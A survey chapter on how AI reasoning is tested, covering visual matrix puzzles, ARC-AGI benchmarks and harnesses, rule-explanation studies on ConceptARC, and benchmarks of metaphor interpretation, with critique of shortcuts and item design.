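GPT-3 did well on letter strings partly because it knew the usual order of the alphabet. Pictures don't depend on that order, and psychologists have used them to test reasoning since 1938, when John Raven published his Progressive Matrices. In a typical matrix, figures form a three-by-three grid with the last one missing, and the solver chooses it from several options. If every row contains a circle, a square and a triangle, and the figures get darker from left to right, the solver needs both patterns to find the answer. The digit matrices that Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 were a written version of this test.

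### Finding the answer without the question

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues published RAVEN, a collection of 70,000 computer-generated matrices, each with eight answer options. Each wrong option was a copy of the right answer with one attribute changed, such as its shape, size or shade. Although this similarity ought to have made the test harder, it allowed a solver to find the right answer without looking at the matrix, by choosing the option with the most common value of each attribute.

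Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle, and of the seven wrong options, two differ from it only in shape, two only in size and three only in shade. Six of the eight options are then triangles, six are large and five are black. A solver who picks the most common shape, size and shade will choose the large black triangle without looking at the matrix. Hu and colleagues showed in 2021 that neural networks could learn to do this. Networks they trained on the options alone did far better than the one in eight expected from guessing.

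Hu and colleagues then changed how the program makes the options. In their version, I-RAVEN, it copies the right answer and changes the copy's shape, then copies both figures and changes the copies' size, then copies all four and changes the copies' shade. Half of the eight options are now triangles, half are large and half are black, in every combination, so the options alone give no clue to the answer. Networks that saw only these options did about as well as guessing. Another repaired version, RAVEN-FAIR, makes each new option by altering a randomly chosen existing one, so the wrong options are no longer all made directly from the right answer.

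Even after these repairs, a network that trains on thousands of RAVEN matrices can learn the rules in advance instead of working them out, because RAVEN uses only a handful of rule types.

### Seeing the pictures

A Bongard problem, named after the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, shows six pictures on the left and six on the right. The solver has to say what distinguishes the two groups, such as large shapes versus small ones, so there are no answer options to exploit. Beger and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which vision-language models did poorly on these problems, mainly because they had trouble perceiving the pictures rather than reasoning about them. Trouble with perception also seems to explain much of their difficulty with RAVEN.

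KiVA, a set of visual analogies that Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues published in 2024, helps to locate such failures. It uses changes to everyday objects that young children can follow, such as one toy becoming two. The solver first says what changed (the number), then how it changed (one more), and finally picks the picture showing the same change in a different object. Models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, were fairly good at saying what had changed but had trouble saying how and applying the change to a new object. Children aged three to five did better at all three stages. The model o1 handled colour and size better than number, rotation and reflection.

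Those scores are two years old and a poor guide to current models, but the stages are still useful for locating where a model fails. A model that can't tell that one toy became two has failed before it reaches the analogy. If it describes the change correctly but picks the wrong picture, the failure is closer to one of transfer.

### Grids with a new rule each time

François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), also from 2019, gives every puzzle its own rule and has the solver construct the answer instead of choosing it. The solver infers a change from a few examples and applies it to a new grid, as in the coloured-grid puzzles of Beger and colleagues, and every cell must be correct. Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend only on ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new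 skills, so the small number of examples is essential to the test.

ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The earlier competition results in the table come from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the latest from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the figure for o3 from Beger and colleagues. The scores are for hidden puzzles, but not always the same ones.

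| Year | Test | Solver | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition's top score | 53.5% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Early version of o3, high effort | 88% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 91.25% |

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format but needs more reasoning steps. People take about 300 seconds on one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. In 2026 four teams passed 85%, which had been the threshold for the grand prize.

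People build competition entries specially for these puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of an openly available language model write and test programs that carry out the puzzle's transformation, and another step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any one component. The score therefore reflects the whole system, including its designer's knowledge of ARC puzzles.

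General-purpose models may have had a similar advantage. The ARC Prize Foundation notes that a company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. This could raise the score even if no hidden puzzle leaked. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on a puzzle given only as numbers, it translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are ARC's usual colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

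Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", as others had altered the alphabet in letter-string puzzles. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The model may have relied on training with the digits, though the symbols could also be harder to read for unrelated reasons. It kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, so familiarity with the digits can't fully explain its success there.

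### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger and colleagues asked for the rule as well as the grid, because a correct grid doesn't show how the solver got it. Their puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell built in 2023 around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids. Besides o3, Beger's team tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human answers came from the 2023 study, in which people recruited online also drew a grid and explained their rule.

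The researchers sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "intended" if it captured the idea the designers had in mind, "unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. The solvers offered four rules for one puzzle, in which each example shows several coloured objects and the changed version lacks the highest and the lowest.

| Solver | Rule, shortened | Verdict |
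|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove every object of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule fits all the examples, but only by coincidence. The colour numbers are just a way to write the grids as text, and red could be 7 instead of 2 without changing the picture. The rule failed on the test grid, where Gemini removed the wrong shapes.

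In another puzzle, Claude's rule differed from the intended one but happened to give the correct grid. The solver sees a row of coloured cells and has to give the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to put the least common numbers in ascending order and return the second, or the only one if there was just one. For a made-up row 2 5 8, both rules give 5. For 5 2 8, the intended answer is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5, so a test needs a row like this to distinguish the two rules.

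o3 got 77.1% right when the grids were written as numbers, or 75.6% when it could also write and run Python code. People got 73%. The next table gives results for the models with Python. The intended-rule columns count every puzzle on which the model stated the intended rule, even if its grid was wrong. The text figures in those columns are calculated from the breakdown that Beger and colleagues published.

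| Model | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

On the text puzzles, o3's grid accuracy was 20 points higher than Claude's, but the two models found the intended rule about equally often. Much of o3's lead came from puzzles that it solved without the intended rule, or where Claude found the rule but applied it incorrectly. For o3, 27% of correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was similar for Gemini and about 19% for Claude.

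With images, the problem was the opposite, and judging the models only by their grids would have underestimated them, because they were better at naming the rule than at drawing the result. Without Python, none of the three models got more than 7% of the grids right. They often misjudged the size of the grid, and such visual mistakes affected about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's. Python helped o3 most, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to locate the cells.

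Some unintended rules would be hard to catch with more test grids. In one puzzle, the solver must find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Lower shapes tend to have more of their area covered, so this rule worked on the examples and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. It would fail only on a new pile whose bottom shape was the least broken up.

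### How much weight the written rules can bear

About 27% of o3's rules were unintended or incorrect, compared with 7% of people's, but this gap is less certain than it looks. If every human rule that the researchers couldn't classify was unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be about 26%. That is unlikely, and the figure was 9% among the human rules they could classify. Unclear human rules are also a different kind of evidence from a model's precise but strange ones, because an unclear rule doesn't count against its author.

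The format also differed, since people saw pictures and the models got their high scores on grids of numbers. People given rows of digits might start sorting the digits too. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had treated high scores on the same number grids as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and they reject that inference. Their reply counters the inference but leaves open whether the shortcuts come from the models or the format.

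A model may also not have used its written rule to solve the puzzle. The rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases, even when the grid was wrong, so the two were at least connected, but a model could still have found the grid first and then looked for a description that fitted it. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rules received the same verdict all three times in only 54–56% of comparable cases. The overall percentages are therefore more reliable than any statement about how a particular model solves a particular puzzle.

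All three models date from 2025. Beger, Yi and Mitchell's *PotARCin* (2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used tasks a computer can mark instead of sorting rules by hand. After seeing the examples for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, each model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, make a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a changed grid to a possible original. Someone who has really learned a rule should be able to use it in all these ways.

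The five models gave the right grid for 63–89% of the puzzles but passed all five tasks for only 21–58%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest grid score, nearly ten points below MiniMax M2.5, but passed all five tasks almost twice as often as MiniMax did. On 50 new puzzles that no model could have trained on, no model passed all five tasks for more than 8%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a solver who got each task right 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Some is also due to unreliability. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it tried each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when it repeated a single task five times. Most of the failures therefore didn't depend on using the rule in a new way.

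The study also found that when a model had written a correct program but then got another task wrong, its wrong answer usually contradicted its own program. This is to be expected, because an answer that breaks a rule can hardly agree with a correct statement of the rule. The mistakes themselves are more revealing than the contradiction. People make such slips too, and the researchers did not test people on the five tasks, so it is hard to say how far below human understanding these scores are.

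### Ten test grids for every rule

A simpler way to expose a rule that gives right answers by luck is to test it more often. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates puzzles for the 16 concepts of ConceptARC. It combines a layout (say, a box surrounded by dots), a way of selecting objects (those inside the box) and an operation (turn them green). From its output they made ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new puzzles for each concept, each with three examples and ten test grids. They checked all the puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

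Qwen3.5-27B got 63.48% of the test grids right, the best result among the tested models that anyone can download. It did much better on rules about position (83% for "center" and 73% for "above and below") than on rules that required comparing or counting objects (40% for "order", 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count").

Qwen solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. If it had either fully grasped or completely missed each rule, the two figures would be equal. If it had had a 63% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten about 1% of the time. So it had fully grasped some rules, while for many others it either had a rule that worked only on certain grids or made mistakes in applying the right one. We can't tell which from the scores, and without human scores on the same puzzles it is unclear how often a person would make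 a mistake in ten attempts. The puzzles themselves are probably not the cause of the failures, since at least one of the models solved all ten grids for 69% of them.

A small network called VARC, trained from scratch on the examples, solved all ten grids for only 2% of the puzzles. When Mondorf and colleagues gave it 24 examples of each rule instead of three, it solved all ten for 58%, well ahead of every language model. A system trained only on these grids can thus become much more reliable with enough examples, which is why Chollet's definition emphasizes how few examples a solver needs.

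To see how Qwen represented the puzzles internally, the researchers also recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, just after it had read the third example. They then measured how often the activations for two puzzles with the same operation, concept or layout were closer together than those for two puzzles that differed in that respect. Chance would give 50%. In the early layers, puzzles with a similar layout tended to be close. In later layers, the operation mattered most, peaking at 73.4%, compared with 64.5% for the concept and 62.5% for the layout at the same point.

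This means that "turn green whatever is inside the box" tended to be closer to "turn green whatever is above the line" than to "delete whatever is inside the box". The grids' appearance explains only part of the effect. When the researchers compared only puzzles whose grids looked alike by measures such as size and colour, the figure for operations fell by less than two points. So the model was grouping puzzles by something less superficial than appearance, but not by the spatial ideas people had used to organise the test.

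Half of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "extend to boundary", are themselves operations, so the contrast between the two labels isn't clean. Mondorf and colleagues also stress that their finding is a correlation. They haven't tested whether changing the activations would make the model perform a different operation, so the model might not use this grouping to solve the puzzles.

### Games without instructions

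ARC and ConceptARC give the solver examples chosen to reveal the rule. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the solver has to find the evidence by playing. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but isn't told what they do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player should have learned earlier. The designers excluded words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

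The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. For each level,

score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²,

with a cap for players who do much better than people. Someone who takes twice as many actions as the human standard earns a quarter of the credit. Thinking between moves is free. Later levels also count for more, since an early one can sometimes be won by luck.

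At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recorded runs to examine how two slightly later models failed. The models often drew analogies from surface similarity. They mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Breakout or Pong, because part of the screen looked similar, and then spent their moves testing the wrong game's rules.

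In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. A grid puzzle would have ended after the first success, with a correct answer reached by an unintended rule. In a game, a false rule that worked once usually fails on a later level, and the player then has a chance to notice the failure and find a better rule. The number of actions also shows how much evidence the player needed.

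The low scores were due partly to the test setup and not only to poor reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. With these settings, it finished all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

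In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared both harnesses on a newer model. A harness is the software that passes the game to a model and returns its moves. In the standard harness, a model retains only the notes it writes. The other harness uses the provider's own features and also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
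|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model and the games are the same in both columns, so most of what the standard harness measures as failure comes from losing track of earlier thoughts. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should cope with the standard harness, which also lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms. The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. With that harness and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median counts only people who completed the level. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with the same kind of harness.

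Smaller systems have improved as well. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder's system tries short series of moves and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and those it has ruled out. The foundation warns against reading too much into results from systems built for the benchmark. In its own trials, a harness that researchers designed around three of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left it at 0% on a different one. Astra's results are stronger evidence, because its harness was not specific to these games and the games were not public. Astra's developers could still have trained it on similar games.

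Astra kept notes on the state of a game in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changes to the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. The critic Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, welcomed this, but adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody knows how robust the ability is. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside them.

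The games also test only a limited kind of transfer. A player carries rules from one level to the next, where the objects and controls look much the same. Few rules carry over between games, because the designers treated two games as too similar if one short program could solve both. Teaching a rule in one game and then using it in another that looks nothing like the first would come closer to testing what the child does with frogs and rain.

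## Tests of metaphor interpretation in text

A test of metaphor can be much simpler than a game and use only a sentence and a question about its meaning. But a metaphor about frogs, ladders or gyms relies on what people already associate with them, so a model might again answer by word association without understanding the metaphor.

### Four ways to ask what a metaphor means

Most tests use one of the formats in this table.

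| Task | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between opposite readings | "The clothing has the smell of a crowded gym." Does it smell pleasant or awful? | Awful |
| Judge whether a second sentence follows | "Came the Spring with all its blunder." Does it follow that the Spring came with all its splendour? | No |
| Choose a replacement for the metaphorical word | "Mark's promotions and progress up the company ladder." Can "hierarchy" or "steps" replace "ladder"? | Only "hierarchy" |
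| Explain the metaphor freely | "A cemetery is a sad theatre." | People score the answer |

The gym example comes from Fig-QA, which Emmy Liu and colleagues published in 2022. Crowd workers wrote about 10,000 figurative sentences in pairs with opposite meanings, such as "This job is a field of flowers" and "This job is a hammer to the knees". Both sentences in a pair have the same two options, here "easy and nice" or "brutal and difficult", and each option is correct for one sentence, so a solver who reads only the options does no better than guessing. But the options also show which quality the metaphor describes. Someone who knows that a hammer to the knees is bad can choose "brutal and difficult" without working out what a job and a hammer have in common.

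In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, designers often write the second sentence by changing a word or two of the first. A solver can then answer the Spring example correctly by judging whether "blunder" and "splendour" mean the same thing, without considering how a season could blunder.

The ladder example comes from the Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset (MUNCH), which Tong describes in detail in the doctoral thesis *Dissecting Incongruity* (2026). The wrong option is close to the literal sense of the metaphorical word, so a solver who only looks for something similar to "ladder" should choose "steps". This design worked less well than Tong expected. In GloVe word vectors, the right replacements tended to be closer to the metaphorical word than the wrong ones were, perhaps because many of the metaphors are conventional. A solver could also ignore the word "ladder"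 and choose the option that best fits "progress up the company ____". Researchers could measure how well this works by replacing the metaphorical word with a blank, much as Johnson and colleagues showed only the third word of an analogy.

Asking for a free explanation of a metaphor removes the chance to compare answer options, but scorers may reward good prose. For example, if the metaphor describes a cemetery as a theatre, a fluent writer can list the usual associations of theatres, and one of them may happen to fit.

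### GPT-4 and the Serbian poets

Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, first gave GPT-4 the Fig-QA test questions. GPT-4 chose the right interpretation 91.27% of the time. People had scored 94.42% and GPT-3 68.41%. Crowd workers wrote the Fig-QA metaphors, and such metaphors are easy to interpret and seldom very original, so the researchers looked for harder ones that GPT-4 was unlikely to have read.

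The researchers used 55 metaphors from Serbian poems of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, translated into English in the form "X is Y". GPT-4 indicated that it could analyse 14 of the poems, but when the researchers removed the lines containing the metaphors, it couldn't restore any of the missing lines. A web search found 19 of the 55 English versions, such as "Love is radiance", in text published online before 2022, so the researchers checked whether GPT-4 did better on those.

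For comparison, 39 psychology students interpreted the metaphors for course credit. GPT-4 answered each item in a new chat and was told to keep to a short sentence. The instructions for the students and GPT-4 didn't include the word "metaphor". Three other students, who didn't know that a machine had written some of the answers, scored them from 0 to 2. An answer earned 2 if it used properties of the source to describe the target aptly. GPT-4's average score was higher than that of any of the 39 students.

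Both GPT-4 and the students scored higher on metaphors that were already online. Since the students showed the same difference, a more likely explanation than contamination is that familiar expressions are easier to interpret. However, GPT-4 gave only one answer per item, so the researchers could have missed a small extra benefit from its training data.

The size of GPT-4's advantage is uncertain, since the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Students working for course credit may also be easier to outperform than people who read poetry. GPT-4's style may have helped it too. It called a cemetery "a melancholic stage where the final acts of life are commemorated", which continues the theatre metaphor more than it explains it. It added that loved ones gather there, presumably as an audience does, but did not state the comparison.

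Ichien and colleagues also reversed the metaphors. When people read "A butterfly is a man", they often wrote about a man who changes as a butterfly does. They restored the original direction in 50% of their answers to reversed metaphors, and GPT-4 did so in 56%, mostly for the same metaphors (the correlation was 0.79). The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4, like people, interprets metaphors as if the speaker meant something sensible. Ignoring word order can't fully explain GPT-4's answers, because a solver that simply related the two nouns would restore the original meaning every time.

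Finally, GPT-4 interpreted eight short poems, six of them unpublished. The poet and editor Koon Woon, who didn't know that a machine had written the interpretations, graded seven of them excellent and one good. He had written three of the poems, so he knew what he had meant by them. By the end he suspected that the critic was an AI, because the readings were correct but formulaic, and weak on how a poem makes a reader feel.

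Nobody seems to have repeated the Serbian experiment with a newer model, but the Fig-QA result has held up. Owers, Simpson and Lewis (2026), in *As Easy as Rocket Science*, found no significant difference between people and either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-405B on the test questions. However, these newer models may have seen Fig-QA in training, whereas GPT-4's training data ended before Fig-QA appeared.

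### Shared words and sentence length

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*. They tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families on five sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored lower on all five sets after the rewriting, though its scores should have risen if metaphor were what made the questions hard.

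The "edits" in the table are the average number of character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other, so pairs with fewer edits share more wording.

| Test | Score, metaphorical | Score, literal | Edits, metaphorical | Edits, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
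| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that the models' apparent grasp of metaphor comes from surface features, learning from examples in the prompt, and linguistic knowledge. The table partly supports the role of surface features. Qwen scored highest on the two sets with the most shared wording, and its score fell most when the rewriting reduced that overlap. But Meta4XNLI, the only set made from naturally occurring text, has by far the least shared wording, and Qwen still did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. Sentence length explains the scores even less well. Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest score, while Meta4XNLI has the longest sentences.

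Some of the literal versions also have the wrong answer in the answer key. In one original, the premise is that a woman was Chanel's muse for seven years, and the conclusion is that she was Chanel's muse. Command R+ changed the premise to say that she had worked as a model for Chanel. The conclusion no longer follows, but the answer key still had yes, so Qwen lost a mark for correctly answering no. It is unclear how many marks were lost this way.

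Even if shared wording explained the whole drop, we couldn't infer that the models don't understand metaphors. Qwen still got 81–89% right after the rewriting. People also need linguistic knowledge to interpret metaphors, so using it is hardly a shortcut. People's scores can depend on wording too, as they did when Lewis and Mitchell removed the parallel sentences from their stories, but few would conclude that those people had never understood the stories. To find out whether models depend on wording more than people do, researchers have to give both the same items.

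### Similes that mean the opposite

Owers and colleagues could make that comparison for negation, because Fig-QA includes human answers. Many of its sentences are similes that negate the quality they mention. "She's as gentle as a shark" means that she isn't gentle, whereas "She's as gentle as a puppy" means that she is very gentle. A solver that looks for shared words will wrongly choose "She's very gentle" over "She's vicious" for the shark sentence. This shortcut doesn't work well on Fig-QA as a whole, where a small model that turned sentences into vectors and chose the option closer to the original got only 57% right.

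The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and four versions of Llama 3. When shown both options and asked which was the better description, every model except Llama-3.1-405B did reliably worse on similes that negate than on similes that intensify. People scored almost the same on both, 93.4% and 94.0% respectively. But people answered only the test portion of Fig-QA, which is smaller, and on that portion GPT-4o-mini was the only model with a statistically reliable gap.

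To check whether negation alone was the problem, Owers and colleagues wrote 256 literal sentences, such as "This is boring", with "It's fun" and "It's not fun" as options. The models did well on these, including the negative ones, and scored noticeably lower only when a simile expressed the negation. Whether the subject was concrete or abstract made no reliable difference to people or models in this format.

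The result reversed when Owers and colleagues joined each option to the original sentence with a phrase such as "In other words" and measured which continuation the model assigned a higher probability. The Llama models now got only about 70–74% right, and did better on similes that negate. The researchers suggest that the training data may have included many such similes used as irony. They also point out that readers outside a test rarely get two interpretations to choose from, so measuring probability may be closer to ordinary use. But a model may assign a high probability to a continuation just because the phrase is common. The comparison with people therefore supports a specific weakness in some models, but its size and even its direction depend on the method.

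### Drift, fixed associations and odd grammar

In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for other signs that models might score well despite shallow processing. This is a different team from the one that made AnaloBench. They published the final version in July 2026 but tested older models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Qwen-Turbo and a small Llama.

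A model's explanation might miss the quality that the metaphor is about. "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" implies that the monks were not honourable, but one model explained it as "the privilege of legal representation". To measure this problem, the researchers represented each sentence as a point in space. For each metaphor, they defined a plane using the points for the human reading, the human reading of its opposite in Fig-QA, and a literal sentence written by a model. They calculated the perpendicular distance from the model's explanation to this plane. The distance was 0.79 for the explanation of the monk metaphor, while the median for o3-mini was 0.10.

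Large distances tend to indicate poor explanations. A student judged 50 of o3-mini's explanations and found 24 of the 25 with very small distances fully correct, but only 7 of the 25 with very large ones. However, the plane passes through the readings of both sentences in a pair, so an explanation that the monks were very honourable could have a distance of zero despite being the opposite of the correct one. The measure can thus detect a change of subject but miss a reversal of meaning. The study also has no distances for explanations by other people, so we don't know how large a distance is normal.

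The seven models all scored between 46% and 52% on a multiple-choice check. One item was "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue". One option said that the blanket does not keep the speaker warm, and the other three said in different ways that it does. Ye and colleagues call the scores close to chance, but chance with four options is 25%. The scores are also hard to reconcile with GPT-4's 91% on the two-option version of Fig-QA. Such similar scores from such different models suggest that the items or the marking may have been faulty.

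Researchers tested whether models associate a metaphorical word with the same literal words regardless of context. They asked the models for 20 literal replacements for each word from the MUNCH dataset, once with the whole sentence and once with the word alone. If the two lists had any word in common, the item scored 1; otherwise, its score was the similarity between the closest two words across the lists. Average scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. For DeepSeek R1, the lists shared a word more than half the time even when the metaphors were relatively new.

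Two lists of 20 can easily have one match. A person asked to replace "attack" might well write "criticism" with or without a sentence about an argument. Ye and colleagues accept that such overlap doesn't prove that a model ignores context. It would be more worrying if the model kept to the usual association when the sentence required a different one. They cite earlier work by Wachowiak and Gromann in which GPT-3 did this, for instance by associating "arm" with war in sentences that had nothing to do with war.

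The last probe tested models on detecting metaphors rather than explaining them. GPT-4 was correct on 35% of the original sentences, and on 44% when the researchers replaced the metaphorical word with a related one of the wrong part of speech, as in "The council complainant by case stated". R1 improved from 29% to 46%. The models may have been using odd grammar as a shortcut for spotting metaphors. But the researchers could alter only about 1,300 of the 2,900 sentences this way, so the improvement may partly reflect which sentences they used.

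The low scores on the original sentences are weaker evidence. In the unaltered version, the council "appealed", which linguists count as a metaphor but few ordinary readers would notice as one. Without human answers to the same question, we can't tell whether the models missed something that people usually see.

### Wrong answers that take the word literally

Tong used MUNCH to test GPT-3.5 and two sizes of the original LLaMA. The models could choose either of the two replacement words, "both" or "neither", so guessing would score 25%. Their average scores ranged from 10% to 33%, depending on the model and the prompt, and were mostly below 25%. GPT-3.5 and the larger LLaMA often chose "both", which was correct for only 45 of the 1,492 items.

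A solver that accepted any word related to "ladder" would accept both "hierarchy" and "steps". Tong infers that the models confuse the source with the target and probably don't reason from one to the other. But a habit of answering "both" would produce similar scores. Owers and colleagues found a comparable habit in newer Llama models, which nearly always chose the first option when they answered in words. Tong compares the models with guessing in this task, not with people, so it is unclear how many items people would get right.

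The models did somewhat better when they had to supply a replacement themselves, although the scoring was strict. On average, GPT-3.5's five most probable suggestions included 32% of the words people gave. Some mismatches were real mistakes, such as replacing the "sides" of a coin with "facets", but others were not. For example, GPT-3.5's answer "odious" for "repulsive" counted as a mismatch because people had written other words, such as "revolting" and "disgusting".

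Tong's thesis also tests whether models can identify why people use metaphors. "I fell in love" is the usual way to say it, whereas "Juliet is the Sun" lets readers find many meanings at once. A model could paraphrase both correctly without recognising this difference. Given nine possible intentions, GPT-4 Turbo chose the same one as the human annotators 43% of the time, or 45% after seeing five examples. Intentions are partly a matter of opinion, so some of the disagreements may not be errors.

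Mazzoli, Suozzi and Lebani (2025), in *Language Models and the Magic of Metaphor*, used both literal and opposite distractors. They took 140 metaphors from Italian parliamentary debates and collected interpretations from about 120 people. For "bureaucratic elephant", the literal distractor was something with a long trunk. For a "safe of excellences", the opposite distractor was something that contains things of little value. They then measured whether six Italian models assigned higher probability to the human interpretations than to either distractor.

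The best model, Minerva-7B, chose the human interpretation 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Always choosing the longest or the shortest option would have scored no better than guessing. Larger versions of Minerva were better at rejecting opposite meanings. But when Mazzoli and colleagues excluded those, the three largest versions chose between the human and literal interpretations no better than chance. A test like Fig-QA, which offers only opposite readings, would not have revealed this weakness. However, the models are small, and Owers and colleagues found that measuring probability gives lower scores than asking models directly.

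Very little of this research covers the strongest current models. The newest models that Owers and colleagues tested date from 2024. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) gave the same questions to 211 students and six models, but the models were GPT-4 and five others with at most 31 billion parameters. As with letter strings, newer models may do far better, so researchers would need to rerun the metaphor tests before claiming that the older failures persist.

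### What a good item needs

A better item would use a new pairing of source and target. It would also help if the solver knew nothing else about the target. "Rain is hopping frogs" is imperfect because everyone knows that heavy rain splashes, so a solver could choose the right reading simply because it is true. An item could instead describe the letters somebody's aunt writes, since nobody can look up what is in them. It could use two sentences about the letters, with the same options for both.

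| Option | "My aunt's letters are hopping frogs" | "My aunt's letters are a ploughing ox" |
|---|---|---|
| She changes the subject every few lines | Right | Opposite |
| She keeps to one subject for pages | Opposite | Right |
| Her letters are green and damp | Literal sense | Irrelevant |
| Her letters are large and have horns | Irrelevant | Literal sense |

Since the right answer depends on the animal, a solver can't pick it from the options alone. Neither of the sensible readings is clearly good or bad, so the solver can't match a pleasant source with a pleasant description. The wording also matters, because if the first option were "She jumps from subject to subject", a solver could match "jumps" with "hopping".

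A follow-up question can test whether a model can use its interpretation of a metaphor. Suppose a text compares an aunt's letters either to an ox, which plods straight ahead, or to frogs, which jump around. The model is told that the first page of a letter is about roses and has to predict the second. The ox suggests more about roses, while the frogs suggest that the second page could be about anything. Another question can test whether the model makes an inference that shouldn't carry over, such as that the aunt writes less in winter because frogs hibernate.

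Researchers would have to give the same questions to people before using them to judge a model. If a third of readers took the frogs to mean that the letters arrive at unpredictable times, the item would have two defensible readings, and a model that chose this one would not have misunderstood it.

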